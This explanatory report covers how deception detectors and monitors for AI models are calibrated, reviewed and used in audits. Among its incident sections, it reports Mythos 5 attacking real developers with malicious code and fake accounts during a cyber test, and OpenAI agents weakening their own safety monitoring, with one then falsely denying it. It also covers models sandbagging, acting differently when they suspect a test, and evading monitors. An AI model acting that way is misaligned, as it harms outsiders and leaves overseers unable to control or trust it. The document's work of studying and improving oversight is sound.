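**Minimising expected cost** is the most complete method because it uses both the base rate and the costs. Twitchell and Fuller (2019), in *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, point out that many papers introducing such systems use signal detection theory to compare techniques but leave out the base rate and costs. They show, with theoretical arguments and an example from real data, that when deception is rare, omitting the base rate makes a system look more accurate, and so more useful, than it is.

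Whether a detector saves money depends on the costs of reviews and missed deceptions as well as on its accuracy. The hypothetical detector from earlier, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, raises 10,790 flags, which would cost about $270,000 to review at $25 each. If each missed deception costs $5,000, the 1,000 deceptions in the traffic would cost $5 million without the detector. With it, the 200 misses and the reviews together would cost about $1.27 million. But if each miss costs only $200, using the same detector would raise the total from $200,000 to about $310,000.

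**Capping the false-positive rate** means choosing the threshold that catches the most deception without exceeding a fixed rate of false alarms. It doesn't require an estimate of the base rate or the harm from a miss, and is convenient for comparing detectors. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a 1% cap to compare their probes with a text monitor based on Kimi K3. On the largest Qwen model, their covariance probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after an agent had begun its secret task.

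Cockpit warnings show why a limit on false alarms is useful. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of these systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no such limit. US regulators once ordered collision warnings on commercial airliners shut down because the warnings were seriously distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

But a cap on the false-positive rate can also sacrifice too much detection. One of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 11% of one kind of attack at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of those attacks at 7.6%. A strict 5% cap would give up nearly all the detection to avoid fairly few false alarms. Anyone considering a cap should therefore check how the detection rate changes on both sides of it.

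False alarms can also fall unfairly on some users even when the average rate is low. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on AI agents that had received planted instructions. A monitor that used no activations raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall, but in 14.3% of the cases involving the messaging service Slack. A 5% cap on the average would do little to protect users who mainly give their agents Slack tasks.

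One way to set the threshold is to fit a **review budget**, the number of cases that people have time to read. If reviewers can read 200 of a million responses, the detector can flag only 0.02% of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, honest responses alone would produce about 50 times that many flags.

With the bell-curve detector, the 200 highest-scoring responses would include about 37 of the 1,000 deceptions, a precision of about 19%. A random sample of 200 responses would probably include none. But the reviewers would never see the other 963 or so deceptions.

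A budget keeps the workload steady, but the share of flags that are correct depends on how common deception is in the traffic. If deception became ten times as common, the top 200 would include about 162 deceptions, so reviewers would find that most flags were right. But the share of all deceptions caught would fall from 3.7% to 1.6%. A developer who tracked only the number of flags would miss both changes.

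When flagged responses get a second look, a review budget is probably the most practical starting point, since managers know how many hours their reviewers have but not the base rate. The expected-cost rule can show whether that budget is too small. In the bell-curve example, the first response beyond the budget still has about a 12% chance of being deceptive, so reading it for $25 is worthwhile if catching a deception saves more than about $200. A cap on false alarms is better suited to automatic blocks, because those false alarms affect users who did nothing wrong.

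### Setting the threshold on real cases

All three methods depend on the calibration set, the honest cases that show a developer where to put the threshold.

The threshold has to be calibrated on the unit that people will judge. If one flagged step is enough to flag an agent's whole task, the relevant score is the highest in each honest task. Gao therefore set thresholds using these maximum scores. Calibrating on separate steps or tokens would cause the same sort of mismatch as the pooled-token error in the role-playing experiment.

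The honest cases also have to resemble real traffic, including hard negatives. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of tidy, curated instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those prompts, depending on the model. Calibrating on real-user prompts gave a better threshold, even when the researchers used no more of them than of the curated instructions.

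Correcting the threshold means catching fewer attacks. On Llama 2, a linear probe trained to detect jailbreaks caught 95% of attacks with the curated threshold, but it also flagged about 20% of real users' harmless prompts. With a threshold based on real prompts, it flagged 4% of them but caught only 71% of attacks. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 36%. Much of the probe's apparent success had come from an unintentionally high false-positive rate.

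The calibration set should contain hard negatives in roughly the same proportion as real traffic. If half of the set is fiction but fiction makes up only 1% of traffic, the threshold will be too strict for everything else. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of hard negative also helps a developer see whether one group of users gets most of the false flags.

Even careful calibration can fail when the tasks change. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of the cases in which the agent behaved safely, but in the test they flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of them. Gao calculated that a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance if the calibration and test cases were alike. Another monitor in the same experiment had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual runs, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour.

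The threshold also needs to be checked again for each new version of the model, because the new version's honest responses may score differently. The statistical guarantee that Gao uses applies to one fixed monitor and one population of cases, and doesn't extend to later releases. Rerunning a fixed set of ordinary tasks would show whether the scores have changed. If they have, the developer can set a new threshold, but a probe that no longer separates honest from deceptive responses needs retraining.

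### How many honest cases are enough?

If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that m independent honest cases produce no flags is (1 − f)ᵐ. With f at 0.1%, that chance drops below 5% once m reaches 2,995, which explains the earlier figure of about 3,000 honest cases for 95% confidence. The same formula gives other sample sizes:

| False-positive rate to rule out | Honest cases needed, with no flags |
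|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if the detector raises no false flags, and about 4,700 if it raises one. The cases also have to be independent, so a hundred steps from one agent's task provide much less evidence than a hundred separate tasks.

In one test, Gao had only 23 independent groups of honest tasks for calibration, too few to guarantee a false-positive rate below even 10%. The monitor therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reported this as an abstention. Reporting a false-positive rate of zero would have been technically true but very misleading.

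Ordinary traffic may also include deceptive responses. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three. A developer who assumes that all 3,000 are honest and raises the threshold until the detector flags none of them may set it just above the scores of the deceptive responses. People should therefore read the highest-scoring responses in the calibration set before treating them as honest. These sample sizes apply only to measuring false alarms, and measuring recall requires a separate set of deceptive cases.

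### Can anyone put a number on the costs?

The National Research Council advised against setting polygraph screening policy by numerical cost-benefit analysis, because its panel saw no scientific basis for putting some of the costs and benefits on a single scale. For example, reasonable people disagree about how to weigh morale at the national laboratories against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. The panel thought scientists should estimate the likely outcomes of each policy and leave the choice to officials who could debate the values involved.

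AI developers face similar problems. They can calculate the cost of the half hour a reviewer spends on a false flag, but it is much harder to put a dollar figure on the harm from publicly accusing a sound model or releasing a deceptive one.

Swets and colleagues had answered this objection three years earlier, writing that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". They note that no court has said how many safe people hospitals should detain to avoid releasing one violent patient. Hospitals still have to decide whom to release, so they make that trade-off without stating it. Stating the trade-off invites criticism, but the criticism may lead to a better threshold.

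If the threshold is left to individual judgement, people with the same test results could be treated very differently. In a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres, cited by Swets and colleagues, a quarter would bring up a shorter life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, and anyone can calculate it. For the bell-curve detector, a 1% cap on false positives puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 13. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that cap makes sense only if a miss is about 76 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is about 760. In a stress test where 1 response in 10 is deceptive, the same cap makes sense only if a false alarm is about one and a half times as harmful as a miss.

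The council's objection is still a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the harm from each error, but setting a threshold doesn't require that precision. If nobody knows whether the base rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the required likelihood ratio is already uncertain by a factor of ten. Developers can instead ask whether the threshold implies a roughly defensible ratio of false positives accepted to misses avoided. A ratio of 76 seems reasonable, or even low, if a positive result leads to a half-hour review of an agent that may have disabled a security control. If it leads to a public accusation, developers would have to be willing to accuse 76 honest models to avoid missing one deceptive one.

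## What should happen after a detector raises a flag?

After a flag, a developer should start with checks that are cheap and easy to undo, and call the output deceptive only if the case survives them. The possible responses need very different amounts of evidence:

| Response | Evidence needed | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | One score above the threshold | Yes, by correcting the record |
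| Rescore it by another method | The same score | Yes |
| Have a person review it | A second flag, or one flag if the possible harm is serious | Yes, apart from the reviewer's time |
| Rerun it with details changed | A discrepancy that the reviewer can't explain | Yes, if the reruns stay inside a simulation |
| Restrict the model | A real chance of serious harm, whatever the cause | Mostly, though users may lose work |
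| Make a formal finding of deception | Records and reruns that leave no good innocent explanation | Barely, because a retraction won't reach everyone who heard the charge |

The order isn't fixed, and a developer may need to restrict a model before anyone has read the transcript. Weak evidence can justify this because a restriction is reversible, so a false alarm does less harm and the cost rule requires a lower probability of deception. Suppose pausing an agent for an hour costs $500 and missing a real deception costs $50,000. A pause is worthwhile if the probability of deception is above about 1%, and a single flag from the invented detector puts it at 7.4%. If a false public accusation would cost $5 million, making the accusation would require a probability above 99%.

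Even a log entry can do harm if somebody later reads it as a verdict, so it should give the score and the detector's version and leave out the word "deception".

### What a second test adds

Suppose the developer takes all the flags that the invented detector raised in a million responses and rescores them with a second test that has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

| Stage | True flags | False flags | Precision |
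|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Second test, with independent errors | 720 | about 500 | 59% |
| Second test, repeating half of the false flags | 720 | 4,995 | 12.6% |

If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test multiplies the odds of deception by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. This makes human review affordable. At $25 a case, reviewing the roughly 1,220 remaining flags costs about $42 per deception caught, compared with $337 for reviewing all 10,790. But only 59% of the remaining flags are correct, which is far too low for a formal finding because about four in ten accusations would be false.

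The bottom row is a realistic risk because the 5% false positive rate was probably measured on ordinary honest responses. The honest responses that reach the second test have already been flagged once, so many of them will be fiction, role-play or confabulation. If the second test also flags half of them, a second flag multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.8.

A developer can find out which row applies by checking, say, 200 of the first detector's flags by hand. About 185 of them will be false. If the second test also flags nine of those 185, its errors look independent, but if it flags 90, it is mostly repeating the first detector's mistakes.

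Tests are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. Two probes trained on the same instructed lies will probably share their mistakes, and a text monitor and a probe may both mistake the same piece of fiction for deception. Comparing an agent's claim with the log of its actions can also give a wrong result, for example if the log is incomplete, but fiction won't cause that error. Claims about goals can't be checked against the log and need reruns instead.

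Anthropic found a similar problem with misses in four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed this incident because they treated that claim as true. A second monitor reading the same reasoning would probably have added little. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, would have stopped the incident.

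The number of deceptions caught and false flags raised also depends on how the tests are combined. The National Research Council distinguishes serial testing, where only cases that fail one test go on to the next, from parallel testing, where failing any test is enough. In series, the two tests here catch 72% of deceptions. In parallel, if their errors are independent, they would catch 98% but raise about 59,000 false flags, and precision would fall to 1.6%. Parallel testing is therefore better for finding cases to read, and serial testing for deciding which cases to pursue.

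### Safeguards for the review

No serious action should rest on a score alone. Investigators should write up the case without the score and check whether it still justifies the action. This avoids the loophole in the Energy Department's polygraph rule, under which even trivial extra evidence is enough.

**Reviewers shouldn't see the detector's score.** The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who see earlier examiners' results will tend to agree with them, which looks like reliability but probably makes the final decision less accurate. Hiding the score isn't enough if the queue contains only flagged cases, so the developer also has to mix in unflagged ones and tell reviewers that it has done so.

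**Reviewers should be able to return a verdict of "unresolved".** If they can choose only between "deceptive" and "honest", they have to guess in hard cases, and anyone reading the totals will mistake those guesses for findings. But an unresolved case shouldn't leave a model under suspicion indefinitely, as happened to the CIA officers whose careers stalled over polygraph results. Each unresolved case should have a review date and a note of what evidence would settle it.

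Recording the outcome of each review shows how well the detector works in use. If reviewers check a random 200 flags and confirm 15, the estimated precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 7.5%, and the true figure is probably between 5% and 12%. Recording the cause of each false flag also shows whether one kind of work, such as fiction, produces most of them.

**Random review of unflagged cases** is the only one of these safeguards that looks for misses across all the traffic, but it takes a lot of reading. The invented detector misses 200 deceptions among about 989,000 unflagged responses. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have only an 18% chance of finding any. Finding none would still be compatible with almost 3,000 missed deceptions, and so a recall as low as 21%. Reading extra cases from just below the threshold would help, but part of the sample should stay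 random because some deceptions may score very low.

### How AISI investigated a false statement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to investigate what Mythos 5 believed after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, the model went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Its reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the test.

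Anyone can see without a detector that the fake accounts were meant to mislead. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It was much less clear whether the model knew that its description of the maintainer as simulated was false.

In August, AISI could not say for certain "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI had also found a cause unrelated to deception. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

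Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then used controlled reruns to test whether a sincere mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers inserted into that summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

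If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

This is good evidence against a simple mistake, but it doesn't show that the model was lying. The copy that answered the question had been prompted to think about harm, while the copy doing the task may never have considered it. Across the models tested, the reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack. The size of the gap also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of it in three models instead of six.

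Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, whereas random errors would have pointed in both directions. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

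They concluded that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", most likely to finish its task, which is neither an honest mistake nor a deliberate lie to whoever was reading the reasoning. They describe their evidence about the cause in training as relatively indirect and acknowledge that much of their other evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers. Another Claude model, Opus 5, classified all the outputs, and it might share some of Mythos 5's blind spots.

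### What Anthropic's reruns add

Anthropic had already used similar methods on three of its own four incidents, which were separate from AISI's. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not yet studied it in the same depth. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. Fresh copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning in about 1% of cases.

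Anthropic then varied who the model was told would read its answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when told that the people running the test wouldn't read the answer. Concealment would produce that pattern, but Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and the wording of the questions also changed the answers in other ways. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, the model withdrew its admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. When the model contradicted itself, at least one of its answers can't have been an honest report of its beliefs, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

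Some reruns suggested that the model was continuing with its plan out of momentum. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A model that returns to its plan after three turns may be careless about its instructions without hiding anything.

In a contrasting case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its belief about permission influenced its actions, as one would expect of a sincere error.

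Anthropic also had to correct its first verdict. In July, it said Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, but by September it regretted making such a strong claim based on what Claude said it believed. A finding of "honest mistake" therefore needs the same standard of evidence as a finding of deception.

Anthropic's October assessment of the AISI incident doesn't settle whether newer models are better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why those models behaved better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Training may have improved the newer model, or it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised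 that suspicion in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. It seems right to treat the improvement as unresolved until someone can test the models without arousing suspicion.

### OpenAI's unexplained denial

OpenAI described a smaller case in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, agents in two instances took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

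The denial was false, but the agent may not have known that. It might have lost track of what it had done, or might not have thought the change weakened anything. Investigators could test the first possibility by showing the agent the log and asking again, and the second by asking about the specific setting it changed. If the agent admitted the change to a colleague but denied it to the safety team, deception would become much more likely. Over-persistence could explain why an agent removed an obstacle, but it explains the later denial less well. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, and leaving the case unresolved was better than choosing the most comfortable explanation.

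### What if there is no time to investigate?

An agent could do serious damage while people argue about what it believed. AISI's findings came out on 23 October, 87 days after the incident. It would have been indefensible for the institute to wait for them before acting.

A temporary restriction doesn't have to wait for a finding of deception. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour. The agents were acting against real people and organisations, which was reason enough to stop them whether they were lying, mistaken or following a badly designed task.

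Any restriction imposed after a flag should be as narrow as the danger allows. Holding one action or withdrawing one permission disrupts users less than suspending the model and takes less evidence to justify. The restriction should also expire unless somebody renews it, because people may come to treat a long suspension as proof of guilt.

This reply works only if the developer can still intervene. Nobody can recall a model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, and stopping an agent halfway through a database repair could do more damage than letting it finish. In those cases, the developer has to do more of the checking before release or before the task begins.

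### What developers publish about their reviews

Developers publish much more about how many transcripts they scan than about what reviewers decide. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

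The initial scan looked for internet access, which is usually harmless, so those numbers don't measure a deception detector's precision. They do show why it is worth checking cases that the first search passed over. In its summary, Anthropic reports 9.2 million transcripts and four incidents, but doesn't say how many of the transcripts a person read or how many were hard to classify. It does say that its staff read flagged outputs from the classifiers used in the investigation, but couldn't check every output by hand.

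In a smaller follow-up, AISI reviewed 122 runs of the cybersecurity challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use agents based on a new model more widely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is long enough to run detectors and read the worst transcripts, but probably too short for reruns like AISI's.

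A verdict's wording can also show how far a review got. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report "no confirmed instances" of sabotage in AISI's tests and list the models' refusals separately. The word "confirmed" allows for cases that reviewers couldn't settle, so a count of those cases would make the finding clearer.

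## What can an audit claim on the strength of detector results?

An audit can report how many outputs a detector flagged, and with some extra work it can estimate how common deception is in the traffic it sampled. Current detectors can't support a confident claim that a model holds a hidden belief, or that it is honest. The table ranks five claims by the evidence they need. Its last column imagines an audit of 10,000 replies using a detector with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

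| Claim | Evidence needed | Result in the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flagged this many replies | A count and the threshold | 150 of 10,000 |
| Deception is this common | A random sample, plus the detector's error rates on similar cases | About 0.7%, if the error rates are right |
| This reply was a lie | Evidence about that reply, such as a log or reruns | About a one-in-three chance from a flag alone |
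| The model holds a hidden belief | Signs of the belief in many settings, and a detector tested on that kind of lie | No estimate |
| The model is honest | High recall on every kind of lie, in every setting that matters | No estimate |

The ranking is rough, since an investigator may be able to establish one lie without knowing how common lying is, for example if a log records that an agent saw its tests fail and then reported that they passed. The last two claims also differ in scope. A single well-tested case can show that a model has a hidden goal, but a claim that a model is honest has to cover every topic and every kind of user.

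### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that lie detectors can serve as one auditing tool among many, and a "strong hope" that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. A moderate signal is enough for the weak hope, because other tools can check what the detector flags. The strong hope requires a detector that works whether or not the model is being honest.

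Audits are meant to prevent harm, and a model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Such a model could sincerely deny the goal, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it. However, the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue a plan over many conversations. A single dangerous action could be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger sign that it would act dangerously again.

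When a probe misses many lies, an unflagged denial is only weak evidence that a model is telling the truth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain goal, and that a model with the goal would always deny it. The model denies it, and a probe with 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate raises no flag. The auditor's estimate should fall only to 6.4%. If the auditor had started at 50%, it should fall to 38%, and getting it down to 5% would take a probe with about 95% recall. Asking the same question again wouldn't help much if the probe missed the lie for a reason that applies every time.

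Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument that an auditor would need for a claim like "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". One team builds models that lie, and a second team tries to catch them. Their contest gives an estimate of how often the detector misses a lie, and the auditor then has to argue that the estimate also applies to the real model. They identify three gaps in this argument:

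- The first team has to prove that its models are lying, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Lies that nobody can yet detect by any method never enter the contest.
- A capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and lie clumsily during it, saving its better lies for later.
- The first team has far less computing power and data than a leading developer. Lies that arise in the developer's own training may be harder to detect than any the team can produce.

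The first gap is already a practical problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and judged that none had strong enough evidence of belief for the strong hope. For three of the families, the builders had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The builders of one set wrote that their models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

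The detectors aren't good enough either, even without the drop in accuracy on trained lies. After a lot of tuning, the best single-layer detector on the model GLM 5.1, excluding monitors that read its reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Cooney and colleagues consider that insufficient for the strong hope but find the weak hope plausible. That seems right, so a detector result belongs in an audit as a reason for further checks.

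### Estimating prevalence from imperfect flags

The share of replies that a detector flags is not the share that are deceptive. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the flagged share p is

p = rb + f(1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test. In the invented audit, p is 1.5%, so b is 0.5% divided by 69%, or 0.72%. That means about 72 of the 10,000 replies are deceptive. The detector caught about 51 of them, so about 99 of its 150 flags are false.

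The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, honest replies alone would account for all 150 flags, and the estimate would drop to zero. Errors in recall change the estimate less here. A recall of 50% would give a prevalence of 1.0%, and a recall of 90% would give 0.56%.

An auditor therefore needs a large set of honest replies. If the 1% figure comes from 1,000 of them, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about −0.2% to 1.7%. Prevalence can't be negative, but the interval includes zero, so the audit would be compatible with no deception. With 10,000 honest replies, the interval narrows to roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. Both intervals treat the recall as known and assume that the honest replies resemble the audited ones, which a larger sample can't guarantee.

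Several recent papers apply the same correction to language models that grade other models' output, which is what a text monitor does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose calibration examples that narrows it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's sampling behaviour, assuming that the calibration cases are independent of the audited ones. An auditor who tunes a monitor on the audited traffic would break that assumption.

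*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. In the invented audit, chance variation in the number of flags moves the prevalence estimate by about 0.35 percentage points either way. A balanced accuracy of 0.52, the median for one probe design on trained lies, means r − f is only 0.04. With such a detector, the same variation in flags would move the estimate by about 6 points either way, making the estimate useless for a behaviour that probably affects less than 1% of replies.

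The correction also assumes that the monitor does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. EleutherAI found that deception probes don't always meet this condition. When a probe scores lies lower than honest answers, more lies could lead to fewer flags. An auditor using error rates from a dataset where the probe worked better would then report that lying had decreased when it had increased.

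Error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing them requires assuming that the judge makes the same errors on both models. This assumption is risky for deception, since models differ in how they write out their reasoning and in how often they falsely confess. An alternative called PPI++ uses human labels on the audited model's own responses. This requires more labelling for each new release, but it seems worth the effort for any figure that will be made public.

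### Reading the flags instead

With only 150 flags, the simplest solution is to read them all. If reviewers confirm 51 as deceptive, the auditor can divide 51 by the recall of 70% and get 73 deceptive replies, or 0.73%. This calculation avoids the false-positive rate, which is the most fragile number in the correction, but it still depends on the recall and on reviewers who can tell a lie from a mistake.

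The same method works on OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which imply that 2.0% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive under OpenAI's definition. If the monitor's precision in ordinary conversations were 40%, instead of the 81% estimated on an internal dataset, the estimate would be 1.0%. A human review of a few hundred flags from those conversations would have made the estimate much more precise.

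Even a good prevalence estimate leaves considerable doubt about whether a particular reply is deceptive. In the invented audit, a flagged reply has about a 34% chance of being deceptive. If the second test from the earlier example also flagged it, and the two tests' errors were independent, the chance would rise to about 90%. An auditor who reported every reply flagged by both tests as deceptive would still be wrong in about one case in ten.

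### What does a clean result show?

Suppose a detector checks n independent cases and flags none. If the share of deceptive cases is b and the recall is r, the chance that the detector misses all of them is at most (1 − br)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nbr). That chance falls to 5% when nbr is about 3. So the 95% upper limit on prevalence is

3 ÷ (n × r)

The limit depends as much on recall as on the number of cases:

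| Cases with no flags | Recall | Upper limit on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 90% | 0.11% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 0.02% |
| Any number | Unknown | None |

An upper limit of 0.2% still allows for 2,000 deceptive replies in a million. The 5% recall row is realistic, because the FIBS probe caught only 5% of the lies told by the model organism trained to underperform in maths. If nobody has measured recall on the relevant kind of lie, the formula gives no upper limit, and a clean scan is weak evidence that the model is honest.

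Zero flags can also indicate a problem. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate should flag about 30 of 3,000 honest replies. If it flags none, the threshold is probably too high for this traffic, and if so, the recall measured elsewhere probably overestimates its recall here. A developer should work out why the scores have shifted before quoting any limit.

More often, the detector will raise some flags and reviewers will clear them all. The same formula then applies, using the combined recall of the detector and the reviewers. If the detector catches 50% of lies and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the combined recall is 40%, and 3,000 cases give a limit of 0.25%. Cases that reviewers couldn't settle don't count as cleared.

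The limit also covers only the population the auditor sampled. An auditor who collected any number of clean replies from the Bird Labs model's conversations with free users would still have no limit for the enterprise customers the model was steering. And 3,000 answers to rewordings of one question about one goal are closer to a single case than to 3,000 independent ones.

### Wording a claim

A press release about the invented audit might contain this sentence:

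> Our lie detector, which is 99% accurate, found that the model lies in 1.5% of its replies.

This claim is unsound for three reasons. The 1.5% is the share of replies flagged, and about two thirds of those flags are false. The 99% is the share of honest replies that the detector doesn't flag, so it doesn't measure how many lies the detector misses. The claim also refers to "the model" in general, although the audit covered only one kind of traffic.

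A sound version is longer:

The probe flagged 150 of 10,000 replies drawn at random from October's customer-service chats. Reviewers judged 49 of them to be knowing falsehoods, cleared 92 and could not decide on nine. In tests, the probe caught 70 of 100 lies told under instruction. If it catches a similar share of lies in these chats, between about 0.4% and 1.2% of the replies were knowing falsehoods. The share it would catch of lies a model learned to tell in training is unknown.

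The range allows for chance in both samples and for the nine unsettled cases. The claim would be unsound in a summary that left out the condition in the fourth sentence.

If a probe flags none of 3,000 replies, and it catches at least half of lies of the relevant kind, an audit can defensibly claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of replies in this traffic contain such a lie. It can't conclude that the model is honest. The audit should also explain why there were no false positives.

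To let readers check such claims, a report should disclose:

- whether it counts steps, replies or whole runs, and what it counts as deception. The mismatched units in *AgentDecept* show why.
- the threshold, and whether the auditor chose it before or after seeing the results.
- the honest cases behind the false-positive rate, including how many there were and what share were fiction, role-play or other hard negatives.
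- recall for each kind of lie, with the number of lies tested, and a plain "not measured" where that applies.
- how many flags people read, and how many of those they confirmed, cleared or left unresolved.
- a range for every estimate that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the sample.

A detailed list of the lies that a monitor misses might help someone evade it, so a developer could reasonably publish only broad categories and show the details to an outside evaluator. This works only if the evaluator is free to tell the public whether the details support the claim.

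### Who can publish such claims now?

Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to the leading companies, on terms that vary a lot. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

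The lack of a veto is a real change from an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under that agreement. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during its review. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they checked the company's reasoning without much of the underlying data.

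Audits of deception could copy the statement about redactions that opens METR's reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

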